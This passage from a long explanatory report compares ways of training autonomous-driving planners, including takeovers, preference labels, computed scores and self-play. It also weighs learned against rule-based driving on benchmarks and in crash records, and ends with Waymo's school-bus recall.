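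The team excluded runs with hardware faults, which left 587 scenes. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. All the left turns are unprotected, like the invented one.

| Model | Successful left turns, of 47 | All successes, of 587 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 20 | 416 | 70.87% |
| Copying the takeovers | 30 | 442 | 75.30% |
| Tuning directly on the scorer | 33 | 454 | 77.34% |
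| Full method | 34 | 479 | 81.60% |

The full method reduced failures from 171 to 108, more than a third. Copying the takeovers helped a lot with left turns, but the model did slightly worse when another vehicle cut in front of it, succeeding in 208 of 245 cases instead of 213. Tuning the planner directly to raise its scores was less effective. Ren and colleagues suggest this was because the planner's trajectories drifted away from the kind the scorer was trained to score.

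Another comparison nearly isolates the effect of the negative marks. When the team trained the scorer without the loss that lowers the scores of recordings before a takeover, the success rate was 77.16%, compared with 81.39% with that loss, a difference of about 25 successes across 591 scenes. The version without the loss still used takeovers to decide which targets it could replace, so this difference probably underestimates the total value of the takeovers.

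The method's lead over simpler methods is less certain than its improvement on the deployed model. With three shifted corrections instead of five, the success rate fell from the main result of 81.60% to 75.93%, hardly better than copying the takeovers. With five stretched copies of each plan instead of three, it fell to 78.62%. The team compared these settings on essentially the same scenes that produced the main result, so the 81.60% may partly reflect settings that happened to suit those scenes. Testing on new scenes would be fairer.

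As in the simulations by Rao and colleagues, the other traffic in these scenes doesn't react to the car, so some mistakes end in a simulated crash that another driver would have prevented by braking. Other scenes may be too easy because the recorded traffic is making way for a manoeuvre that the simulated car never attempts.

The test of success also doesn't match the reasons for many of the takeovers. Navigation and lane changes accounted for 69% of the raw takeovers, but the checks that Ren and colleagues name do not include taking the right exit or leaving other drivers enough room. The deployed model passed 71% of the scenes without human help, so many of the takeovers may not have been needed to prevent a crash, or the checks may not cover what worried the driver. Because every scene comes from a takeover, the test can't measure whether ordinary driving got better or worse.

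### Teaching a beginner in a simulator

Cai and colleagues also used human takeovers, but their policy started untrained. It drove in MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic, and received 259 numbers describing its surroundings instead of camera images. A program predicted where the car would be over the next second and drew the path on a screen. If the path led to a crash or off the road, the person took control with an Xbox gamepad.

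The policy copied the person's actions during each takeover and also learned from the preference pairs described earlier. After 10,000 steps of driving, 2,900 of them by the person, it completed 76% of its test drives on roads outside the training set. The whole process took 12 minutes on a desktop computer. The best competing method completed 46% of its test drives, and a human driver completed 95%.

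A policy trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of the test drives. It had almost seven times as much human driving to learn from as the policy trained with takeovers, but all of it came from situations that a competent driver gets into. It therefore had no examples of what to do after its own mistakes, which takeovers provide.

Cai and colleagues then tested each part of the method separately. Because experiments with people are slow and vary a lot, they replaced the person with an expert neural network that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The full method had a success rate of 81%, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for preferences alone. The expert also drove for 5,800 of the 10,000 steps when the policy learned from preferences alone, compared with 1,800 for the full method.

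This is the section's clearest evidence on what labels can do without demonstrations, and it is discouraging. The preferences nearly doubled the success rate when the policy also copied the expert, but the policy learned very little from preferences alone. A good-or-bad label contains even less information than one of these preference pairs, which include the action that the expert took. However, the result comes from one simulator, one loss function and a short training run, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

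### When a program takes over

Researchers often avoid the cost of human drivers by letting a program supervise the model. TakeVLA, the method that *Learning from Mistakes* introduces, does this in the CARLA driving simulator. Its expert is a rule-based program called PDM-Lite, which can read the exact position of everything in the simulated world. The program takes over in three situations:

- it would slow down behind another vehicle, but the model has not reacted for half a second
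- the car will hit something within a second at its current velocity
- the car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed chances to change lane

The model learns to copy the program's driving during each 2.5-second takeover. For the second before the takeover, it learns only to write a better instruction for what it should do. An instruction to decelerate behind another vehicle might become "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model's driving depends partly on the text it generates, so the developers expected a more urgent instruction to make it brake earlier.

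The model then trains by reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. Its reward falls as the model moves away from the expert's path, and drops by 30 for each simulated time step in which the model overlaps another road user.

TakeVLA scored 89.72 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes. That was 4.93 points more than SimLingo, the model it was based on. The average time to collision also rose by 11.76%, so the car kept a larger safety margin. But SimLingo had already learned from about 3.1 million frames of driving by the expert PDM-Lite. The takeovers added demonstrations by the same expert in situations where the model had gone wrong, and no person judged any of the driving to be bad.

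TakeAD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, turns simulated takeovers into preference pairs and repeats the process over several rounds. *Learning from Mistakes* credits it with significant closed-loop gains but criticizes it for learning only from the period after a takeover and not exploring alternatives. When Ren and colleagues trained their own scorer on TakeAD-inspired pairs, the success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for unpaired labels. This isn't a direct test of TakeAD, because the pairs were used in a different system.

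World Engine, also from 2026, uses takeovers less directly. According to Ren and colleagues, it searches real driving logs for dangerous situations, generates variations in which other vehicles behave differently, and uses these for post-training. Takeovers can help find the difficult scenes, but the training signal comes mainly from simulated rewards or generated demonstrations. Its developers report improvements in on-road tests, and no other recent system in this comparison has evidence from real roads.

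### Labels from a scoring program

Chen and colleagues applied their version of KTO to a planner called EMPlan. EMPlan first learned from human trajectories and computed scores, then from good and bad sets of trajectories chosen by a scoring program. This second stage raised its score from 88.3 to 89.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test that simulates a single four-second plan against recorded traffic.

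The good and bad sets may have contributed most of this small gain or almost none, because the post-training also needed a second loss to keep it stable, and Chen and colleagues don't report a version without KTO. In combination with KTO, one version of the second loss gave 89.0 and another gave 89.6.

DriveSTA, by Rao and colleagues, trains its planner from the start on both computed scores and the human trajectory in each scene. About 49% of the simulated variations on that trajectory had a perfect score and 34% had zero. These scores are far more balanced than the labels on real driving, so each one carries more information.

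DriveSTA scored 95.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for ChainFlow-VLA, the planner it was based on. Recorded human drivers also score 94.8, according to Chen and colleagues. The humans scored perfectly on avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area, while DriveSTA averaged 99.2 on each. DriveSTA's combined score was higher because it made more progress along the road. Few people would call this better driving than a human's, and the comparison shows how much such results depend on the weights in the scoring formula.

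The benefit carried over to HUGSIM, the closed-loop simulator described earlier. DriveSTA averaged 44.0, compared with 39.4 for the best competing planner trained on a similar amount of data. On the extreme scenes, DriveSTA averaged only 25.3. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration once and used scores on the NAVSIM test itself to choose which saved version to report, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The 0.64-point improvement on NAVSIM that they attribute to the alternative trajectories is therefore less convincing than the lead on HUGSIM.

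Scoring each plan separately also doesn't measure how well successive plans agree. When Rao and colleagues added simulated scenes to the training data, the overall score on a harder benchmark rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but a measure of consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the simulated continuations of those scenes. A car that makes a new plan ten times a second could be unpleasant to ride in even if every plan scores well.

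### Learning without human demonstrations

ZTRS, by Li and colleagues, makes the most extensive use of computed scores. Scoring all 16,384 of its trajectories in each of about 103,000 recorded scenes produces about 1.7 billion scores. A person assigning one score per second would need more than 50 years of nonstop work.

The team compared several ways of training the same planner on ordinary scenes:

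| What the planner learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying the human trajectory | 86.2 |
| Copying the highest-scoring trajectory | 76.7 |
| Scores of all 16,384 trajectories | 84.2 |
| The same scores, with a penalty for jerky changes between plans | 85.3 |

A planner trained to copy only the best trajectory performed poorly. Li and colleagues explain that many trajectories in a scene can have high scores, so the planner can't learn the pattern behind them from just one. A planner trained on scores for the whole set, including the bad trajectories, did almost as well as one that had learned from people.

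ZTRS outscored a comparable planner trained on human demonstrations when the researchers transferred both to HUGSIM, by 66.9 to 57.8 on the easy scenes and 9.8 to 5.8 on the extreme ones. The paper gives two different overall scores, 28.9 and 32.9, so the results by difficulty are a safer guide. UniAD, an older planner, scored higher than ZTRS on the hard and extreme scenes, although UniAD's training data partly overlapped with the test scenes.

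Engineers chose the rules behind all these scores, and their choices changed how the planner drove. With only the safety rules, it had the best collision mark, 98.6, but its progress mark was 63.3. Adding rules for progress and comfort raised the progress mark to 84.1 and lowered the collision mark to 97.8. The progress rule measured each trajectory's progress along a route from a hand-written planner. ZTRS still depends on recorded human driving for its fixed set of trajectories.

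In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used no human driving data for training. They trained one policy from scratch by self-play, with the policy controlling all the vehicles in a simulator over 1.6 billion kilometres. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching destinations and penalties for events such as collisions. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also beat earlier systems on benchmarks that used recorded human traffic.

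This is strong evidence that a driving policy can develop without demonstrations. It does not test perception, however, because the policy receives the positions of vehicles, the map and the traffic signals directly instead of camera images. Engineers again wrote the reward, and nobody labelled any of the 1.6 billion kilometres of driving as good or bad.

Rao and colleagues describe DriveZero (2026) as a camera-based student that learns from the driving of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the scene. They list its HUGSIM score as 39.4, or 46.6 with more training data, almost the same as the 46.7 that DriveSTA reached with more data. In simulation, then, human demonstrations no longer give camera-based planners a clear advantage over driving that a program has learned from a written reward.

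### Which systems built a policy from labels

The results in the table don't form a ranking because they come from different tests, which range from a single simulated plan to driving on a road. Guan and colleagues warn that inconsistent evaluations make progress hard to interpret.

| System | Training signal | Starting point | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve's 2018 car | Human takeovers and speed | Random weights | 250 m of private road | No takeovers after 15 minutes of training |
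| Training on 11,162 takeovers | Human takeovers and demonstrations | Model trained on expert driving | Rebuilt scenes, closed loop | Success rose from 70.87% to 81.60% |
| Predictive preference learning (Cai and colleagues) | Human takeovers, copied and paired | Untrained policy | MetaDrive, closed loop | 76% success |
| TakeAD | Pairs from simulated takeovers | Model that could already drive | Simulator, closed loop | Significant gains |
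| TakeVLA | Takeovers by a program | Model trained on the same program's driving | Bench2Drive, closed loop | 89.72, up 4.93 |
| World Engine | Mainly simulated rewards | Model that could already drive | Includes road tests | Improvement on the road |
| EMPlan | Computed good and bad sets | Planner trained on human driving and scores | NAVSIM, single plans | Score rose from 88.3 to 89.6 |
| DriveSTA | Human trajectories and computed scores | New planner with pretrained image networks | HUGSIM, closed loop | 44.0 |
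| ZTRS | Computed scores | New planner with pretrained image networks | HUGSIM, closed loop | 66.9 on easy scenes, 9.8 on extreme ones |
| Self-play | Written reward | Untrained policy | Several simulators | 17.5 simulated years between incidents |

The post-training systems, including the one that used 11,162 takeovers, refined a policy that had already learned to drive in another way. Training on takeovers has substantially improved such policies on difficult scenes, and part of the improvement seems to come from the negative labels themselves. These results support using labels to correct a competent driver, but they don't show that labels could have produced one.

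ZTRS and self-play produced new policies without copying a human driver, but they needed an enormous number of judgements, which only a program could provide. To use human judgements instead, developers would probably have to train a scorer on a small sample labelled by people and let it judge the rest. The policy would then also learn the scorer's mistakes.

Cai and colleagues trained a driving policy on human takeovers, but the result depended on copying the human's driving as well. Only Wayve's 2018 car learned from a person's interventions without copying that person's driving. Engineers specified its reward for speed, and it learned to follow one lane.

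## Does learned driving do better than engineered driving?

Most of the learned planners described so far were tested against other learned planners, so their scores don't show whether engineered control software would have driven better. Researchers have compared the two directly in simulation, where every planner can face the same scenes. Records from real fleets cover far more driving, but the companies' cars differ in so much besides their software that the records can't show which approach drives better.

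Supporters of learned driving point to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. The six-second rule for the invented left turn fails if the van's driver stops and flashes the headlights to let the car through, or if a police officer waves it across. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, said in the July 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens. Human drivers stay safe, he said, because they adapt conservatively when they don't know what comes next. Good drivers do this, but a network trained on their driving won't necessarily be cautious in the same situations.

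Modules can also drop information that a later step needs. If the perception module reports the van only as a box with a position and a speed, the planner never receives the headlight flash, which an end-to-end system could learn to use. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds that end-to-end training shifts developers' work from fitting software together to preparing data, so more training might improve the whole system at once.

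The case for engineering is that people already know a great deal about driving. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following another vehicle, sets

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin, and a the highest acceleration allowed. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration tails off near the target speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and a fixed margin of 20 metres. When the vehicle ahead is 80 metres away, the car accelerates at 0.74 m/s². At 20 metres it slows gently, and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2 m/s². An engineer can produce this behaviour by choosing a few numbers, without training data.

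A learned policy can also easily miss traffic law, even though the rules are easy to write down. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of the real city where they hope to deploy them. The policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Both are faults in the reward that a better one might fix, but someone would then be writing traffic law into the reward instead of into the planner.

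### The argument about sample size

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make a mathematical case for engineering in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They use "semantic abstraction" to mean building a system from parts with a clear meaning, such as a vehicle detector. Each part can be a trained network, so their argument is about whether to use intermediate concepts, not whether to use machine learning.

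Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin with testing. Suppose a system may fail on at most a share ε of its inputs, and engineers want to distinguish it from one that fails on a share 2ε. The worse system fails once per 1/(2ε) inputs on average. If ε is one in a billion, that is one failure per 500 million inputs, so with far fewer tests both systems would probably look perfect. The researchers expect that training such a system would take several orders of magnitude more examples than testing it.

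Splitting the problem into parts can reduce these numbers. For the car to hit a vehicle that it failed to detect, two things have to happen together. The detector misses a vehicle (call this z₁), and a vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂). The probability of both is

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂).

If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it is at most the product of the two separate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this assumption reasonable because dangerous vehicles are usually close. Suppose the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, and one scene in 1,000 has a vehicle in a dangerous position. The failure rate is then at most one in 10 million, but a few hundred thousand examples would be enough to estimate both probabilities.

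Adding a radar detector gives a third factor. In general, for T events that must all occur,

P(all T events) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

where c limits how much more likely each event becomes once the earlier ones have occurred. With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. No test fleet could measure a rate that low.

The argument works only if c is small. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million in ordinary conditions, but one in ten when wet snow covers the sensors, which happens 0.1% of the time. Each sensor then misses about one vehicle in 10,000 overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same vehicle about once in 100 million cases. Because the snow affects both sensors, they both miss it about once in 100,000 cases, which is 1,000 times as often, so c is about 1,000.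 To show that c is small, engineers would have to measure how often the parts fail together, but the argument was meant to make measuring such rare events unnecessary. They can deliberately test in snow, but they can't test for shared causes they haven't thought of.

The assumption about dangerous vehicles is also doubtful. A car doesn't brake for a vehicle it hasn't detected, so a missed detection can create a dangerous situation. In 30% of the rapid-closing cases that Wang and Zhou's reviewers watched, the sensor record of the vehicle ahead was missing or wrong. That figure is hard to reconcile with the assumption unless the records also miss a large share of harmless vehicles.

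To get from the parts to the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails | every module works),

provided that all the modules work at least half the time. They take the last term to be close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it contains. But it also contains the police officer who waves the car across. The detector may see the officer and the van correctly and the controller may hold the brake exactly as instructed, yet the car is stuck because nobody wrote the rule. This is the kind of failure that Badrinarayanan calls brittle. Measuring how often it happens takes about as many tests as measuring the failures of an end-to-end system.

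The argument therefore gives engineers a good reason to train and test on intermediate concepts, but it doesn't prove that an end-to-end system needs exponentially more data. Later theory, about sequence models rather than driving, suggests a smaller difference. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers models that reach an answer by applying the same learned step T times. The number of training examples needed grows at most in proportion to T when the examples show only the final answers, and doesn't grow with T when they show every step.

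Sometimes the intermediate step is harder to learn than the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the step takes many examples but learning the final answer takes none, because every possible step leads to the same answer. For instance, a car that has to wait for anything approaching doesn't need to learn to tell a van from a lorry.

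Developers also no longer have to choose one kind of training. Ren and colleagues' model has a separate output for detected objects, so its developers can train and test detection by itself, although that doesn't guarantee that the planner uses the detections.

### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

The best-known direct comparison, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), favoured engineered driving. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, each simulated for 15 seconds. Each scene is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort, and an at-fault collision usually reduces the score to zero. In the reactive version of the test, the other vehicles respond to the car, and in the non-reactive version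 they repeat their recorded movements.

The Intelligent Driver Model scored 77 in reactive traffic and 76 in non-reactive traffic. The best learned planner, PlanCNN, scored 72 and 73 respectively, and Urban Driver, also learned, scored 50 and 53. Dauner and colleagues extended the Intelligent Driver Model into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92 and 93. It finds the centre line of the lane to follow and makes 15 proposals from five target speeds and three sideways positions. It simulates each proposal, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the one that scores best on rules for safety, progress and comfort. A hybrid that drove the same way, with learned adjustments only to the later part of each plan, finished first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

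The learned planners did better in the open-loop test, which only compares a plan with what the human driver did. In that test, a small network that ignored all other vehicles scored 86, while PDM-Closed scored 42. When the network had to drive, its small errors accumulated and its score fell to between 50 and 54. Dauner and colleagues conclude that accurate imitation of a recording is a poor guide to driving ability. This is evidence against training by imitation alone more than against learning in general.

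The test also suited PDM-Closed. Every planner received the exact positions of all road users and a detailed map, so perception errors could not affect the results. PDM-Closed chose its proposals with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's, and it never changed lanes. In the reactive test, the Intelligent Driver Model also drove the surrounding traffic. The nuPlan team's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that this may give a planner based on the same model an unfair advantage.

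Better predictions of what other road users will do also hardly raise a planner's score on Val14, though a learned planner might be expected to excel at prediction. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that replacing PDM-Closed's crude forecasts with perfect ones raised its non-reactive score only from 92.84 to 93.80.

### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since closed the gap. The table gives reactive scores collected in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). It includes scores on Val14 and on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians.

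| Planner | How it plans | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, then rule-based selection | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 94.18 | 54.10 |

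Gigaflow, the self-play policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, beat PDM-Closed by 1.7 points without having seen any nuPlan data, whereas planners that learned only by imitation are still well behind. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) also used reinforcement learning, training a planner with a simple reward on 500 million simulated samples, and report that it was the best learned planner on nuPlan. These results suggest that the weakness Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 came largely from imitation. They give little support to training on human labels, since both policies learned from rewards that engineers wrote.

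Adding a few rules can improve a learned planner. FlowDrive* adds more varied proposals and a rule-based step that selects among them to FlowDrive, and it scores 7.6 points higher on Val14. In *MDG* (2025), planners with rule-based scoring also stayed slightly ahead of the purely learned planner.

Mosaic takes proposals from both PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, rejects any that it predicts will cause a collision, and follows the best of the rest. The two planners scored equally in 52.6% of time steps, while PDM-Closed scored higher in 28.8% and FlowDrive* in 18.6%. In the ten interPlan scenes with crashed cars, each planner scored zero alone and Mosaic scored 29.80. Ten scenes is a very small sample, but the gain over all 80 scenes is large.

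But combining the planners didn't reduce collisions. In their original forms, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each caused 25 at-fault collisions on Val14. With Mosaic's stricter collision check and harder emergency braking, PDM-Closed alone caused 17, FlowDrive* alone 15, and the combination 16 (40 without the check). Le Large and colleagues say no planner could have avoided ten of those 16, which they attribute to flaws in the benchmark. Val14 therefore has little room left to show which kind of planner is safer.

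Changing the simulated traffic can reverse the ranking. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model with ones driven by a neural network, and these yield, cut in and swerve a little as people do. On a set of hard scenes, the score of PDM-Closed, which is engineered, fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of Diffusion Planner, which is learned, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, by 90.62 to 88.46.

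Peng and colleagues consider the new traffic fairer, and by their measurements it resembles recorded traffic more closely. But the network that controls it is similar to Diffusion Planner, so the test may now be biased towards learned planners instead of rule-based ones. The safest conclusion is that rule-based planners do very well in ordinary traffic and lose much of their advantage when other drivers behave less predictably.

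None of these comparisons tests whether modules lose information at their interfaces, because every nuPlan planner starts from the same perfect list of positions. To test that, researchers would have to give an engineered system and an end-to-end system the same camera images and let both drive.

### What more data buys

If learned driving improves steadily with data, its present scores matter less than its trend. Naumann and colleagues measured the trend with recordings from NVIDIA's cars in more than ten countries. They trained a simple end-to-end network on sets of recordings, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The network received an image from the front camera, the car's motion and a navigation instruction, and returned a three-second trajectory. They measured how far the end of that trajectory was from where the human driver went.

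Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. With errors scaled so that the largest one, from the smallest dataset, equals 1, a curve of this form fitted the results:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396).

As the data grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches 0.543. At 8,192 hours the curve gives an error of 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce it by only about another 7%. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 additional hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. They add that such forecasts tend to be optimistic.

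That limit applies to one small network. A larger image network, which increased the total from 18.4 to 31.5 million adjustable numbers, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. The kind of data matters too. Turns made up 5.2% of the recordings, and the error on turns was about twice that on lane keeping. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found adding rare scenarios more effective than adding randomly chosen ones.

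In closed-loop tests, Naumann and colleagues let the networks drive in two simulated highway scenes with very little traffic. The distance the car drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling. Neither altered training images nor a larger planning network helped. The team attributes the plateau partly to the way small errors build up in imitation learning. NVIDIA's 2020 lane-keeping system drove hundreds of times as far between takeovers on real highways, so the plateau is probably due more to this simple training method or the simulator than to a limit of end-to-end driving.

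Waymo's researchers found a better trend in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), where closed-loop results also improved as models and datasets grew. They recommend growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Their models are quite different from NVIDIA's test network because they predict the movements of other road users together with the car's own plan. More data can evidently improve closed-loop driving, but only if the model and training method can make use of it.

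Tesla's progress has been uneven, as far as outsiders can tell. Its labelling office in Utah displayed the miles between driver interventions on two large screens. A former employee told Reuters that the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Others said that each update to Full Self-Driving improved some behaviours and worsened others. Retraining a whole system can damage parts that already worked, and these accounts are consistent with that, though they are recollections rather than measurements.

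### What the companies deploy

Waymo runs the largest driverless service of the four companies compared here, with paid rides in about a dozen cities by July 2026. Its cars combine end-to-end AI with detailed maps and a more conventional layer of written rules. The company told Reuters, in the report carried by TimesLIVE, that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

Tesla's end-to-end system, Full Self-Driving, uses only cameras, and customers have to supervise it at all times. Nearly a year after launching its robotaxi pilot in Austin, Tesla had only about 50 cars in service there, some still with a safety monitor in the front seat. Elon Musk has said that the software doesn't need detailed local maps, but two former employees told Reuters that Tesla spent months filming and annotating the Austin service area before the launch.

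Wayve designs its end-to-end software to work with different sensors and chips so that carmakers can license it. Nissan plans to put the system in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. The system builds a safety map of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. Wayve says it has tested its cars successfully in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks. If so, that is an advantage over Waymo's approach, but successful tests in many cities are weak evidence of how often a car would crash over millions of miles without supervision.

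Mobileye, where Shashua is chief executive, has stayed closest to the 2016 argument. The self-driving design it has promoted since the early 2020s has one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and laser scanners, so the car would miss a vehicle only if both systems did. Written rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, set the minimum distances the car must keep.

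All four companies use learned networks extensively, but they differ in how much hand-written structure they keep around them. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy, but told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

### Reading the crash records

Waymo has the strongest published safety record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities in a peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so these percentages are imprecise, but differences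 this large are unlikely to be chance.

The comparison is suited to testing whether Waymo's service is safer than human driving. Nobody supervises from the driver's seat, and according to Reuters, Waymo adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods its cars drive through and compares crashes of the same severity.

Tesla's best-known claim fails on that last point. From July 2025 its executives said that cars using its driver-assistance systems were ten times safer, meaning they travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters found that Tesla had counted only its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes that required towing. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag, so the comparison included mild crashes for human drivers but not for Tesla. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator,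 repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times the distance to about three times, and two other researchers checked his calculation.

Even the threefold figure doesn't measure the software's safety. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have features such as automatic emergency braking that prevent crashes.

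Tesla's own data also shows that drivers use Full Self-Driving mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. This can distort comparisons of miles driven between crashes. Suppose any driver, human or machine, crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per 1 million in towns. A driver who splits the distance evenly averages 1.6 million miles between crashes, and one who drives 90% on highways averages 3.1 million. The second looks almost twice as safe, although both crash at the same rate on each type of road.

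The supervising driver's effect is even harder to correct for. Drivers improve the software's record when they take over before a crash, and they remove the hardest miles from it when they switch the system off in difficult traffic. The statistics therefore measure the driver and the system together and can't show how the system would do alone. Reuters concluded that it was doubtful whether Full Self-Driving is any safer.

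Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's doesn't show how much Waymo's written rules contribute, because Waymo also has laser scanners and radar, detailed maps and a limited service area, and it has designed its service to run without a driver. Any of these could account for a large part of its record. Waymo's cars also use end-to-end learning, so their success shows that a mixed system can drive well in mapped cities, but not how the cars would do without the rules.

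A developer could isolate the effect of learning by putting engineered and learned planners in identical cars, with the same sensors and maps, and assigning trips to them at random. If the relevant crashes happen about once per million miles, each planner would have to drive about 350 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in crash rates. That is more than six times the distance in Waymo's study, and the developer would have to leave both planners unchanged throughout.

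## Can a learned controller be checked and corrected, and who answers for it?

Developers often change driving systems because they keep finding faults to correct. For example, both Waymo's and Tesla's cars have driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers in the United States must stop for these buses, usually in both directions if the road is undivided. Waymo's software includes written rules that engineers can edit, while Tesla relies mainly on retraining to correct faults.

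### Changing a written rule

Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out.

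The rule about priority vehicles was older than this release and had not caused the behaviour before. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average. The fault came from combining the two, so testing each alone could easily have missed it.

Such a cause is easier to trace when prediction and giving way are separate steps. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, identified the cause in October, and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the corrected software, staying still for a bus with flashing red lights takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. That change could have side effects, such as a car blocking an ambulance behind it while waiting for a school bus, so engineers would need to test scenes like this as well as the original ones.

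The correction was precise, but Waymo's cars went on passing school buses. School Transportation News quotes a 20 November memo in which the Austin school district counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases there since May, which suggests some happened before the August release and had another cause.

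The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a human mistake in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and its software then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. As far as the report shows, the priority rule that Waymo had corrected in November played no part.

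Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's correction was adequate, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody seeing the violation. Every Austin school bus has several cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but other districts may have fewer.

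### Changing the training data

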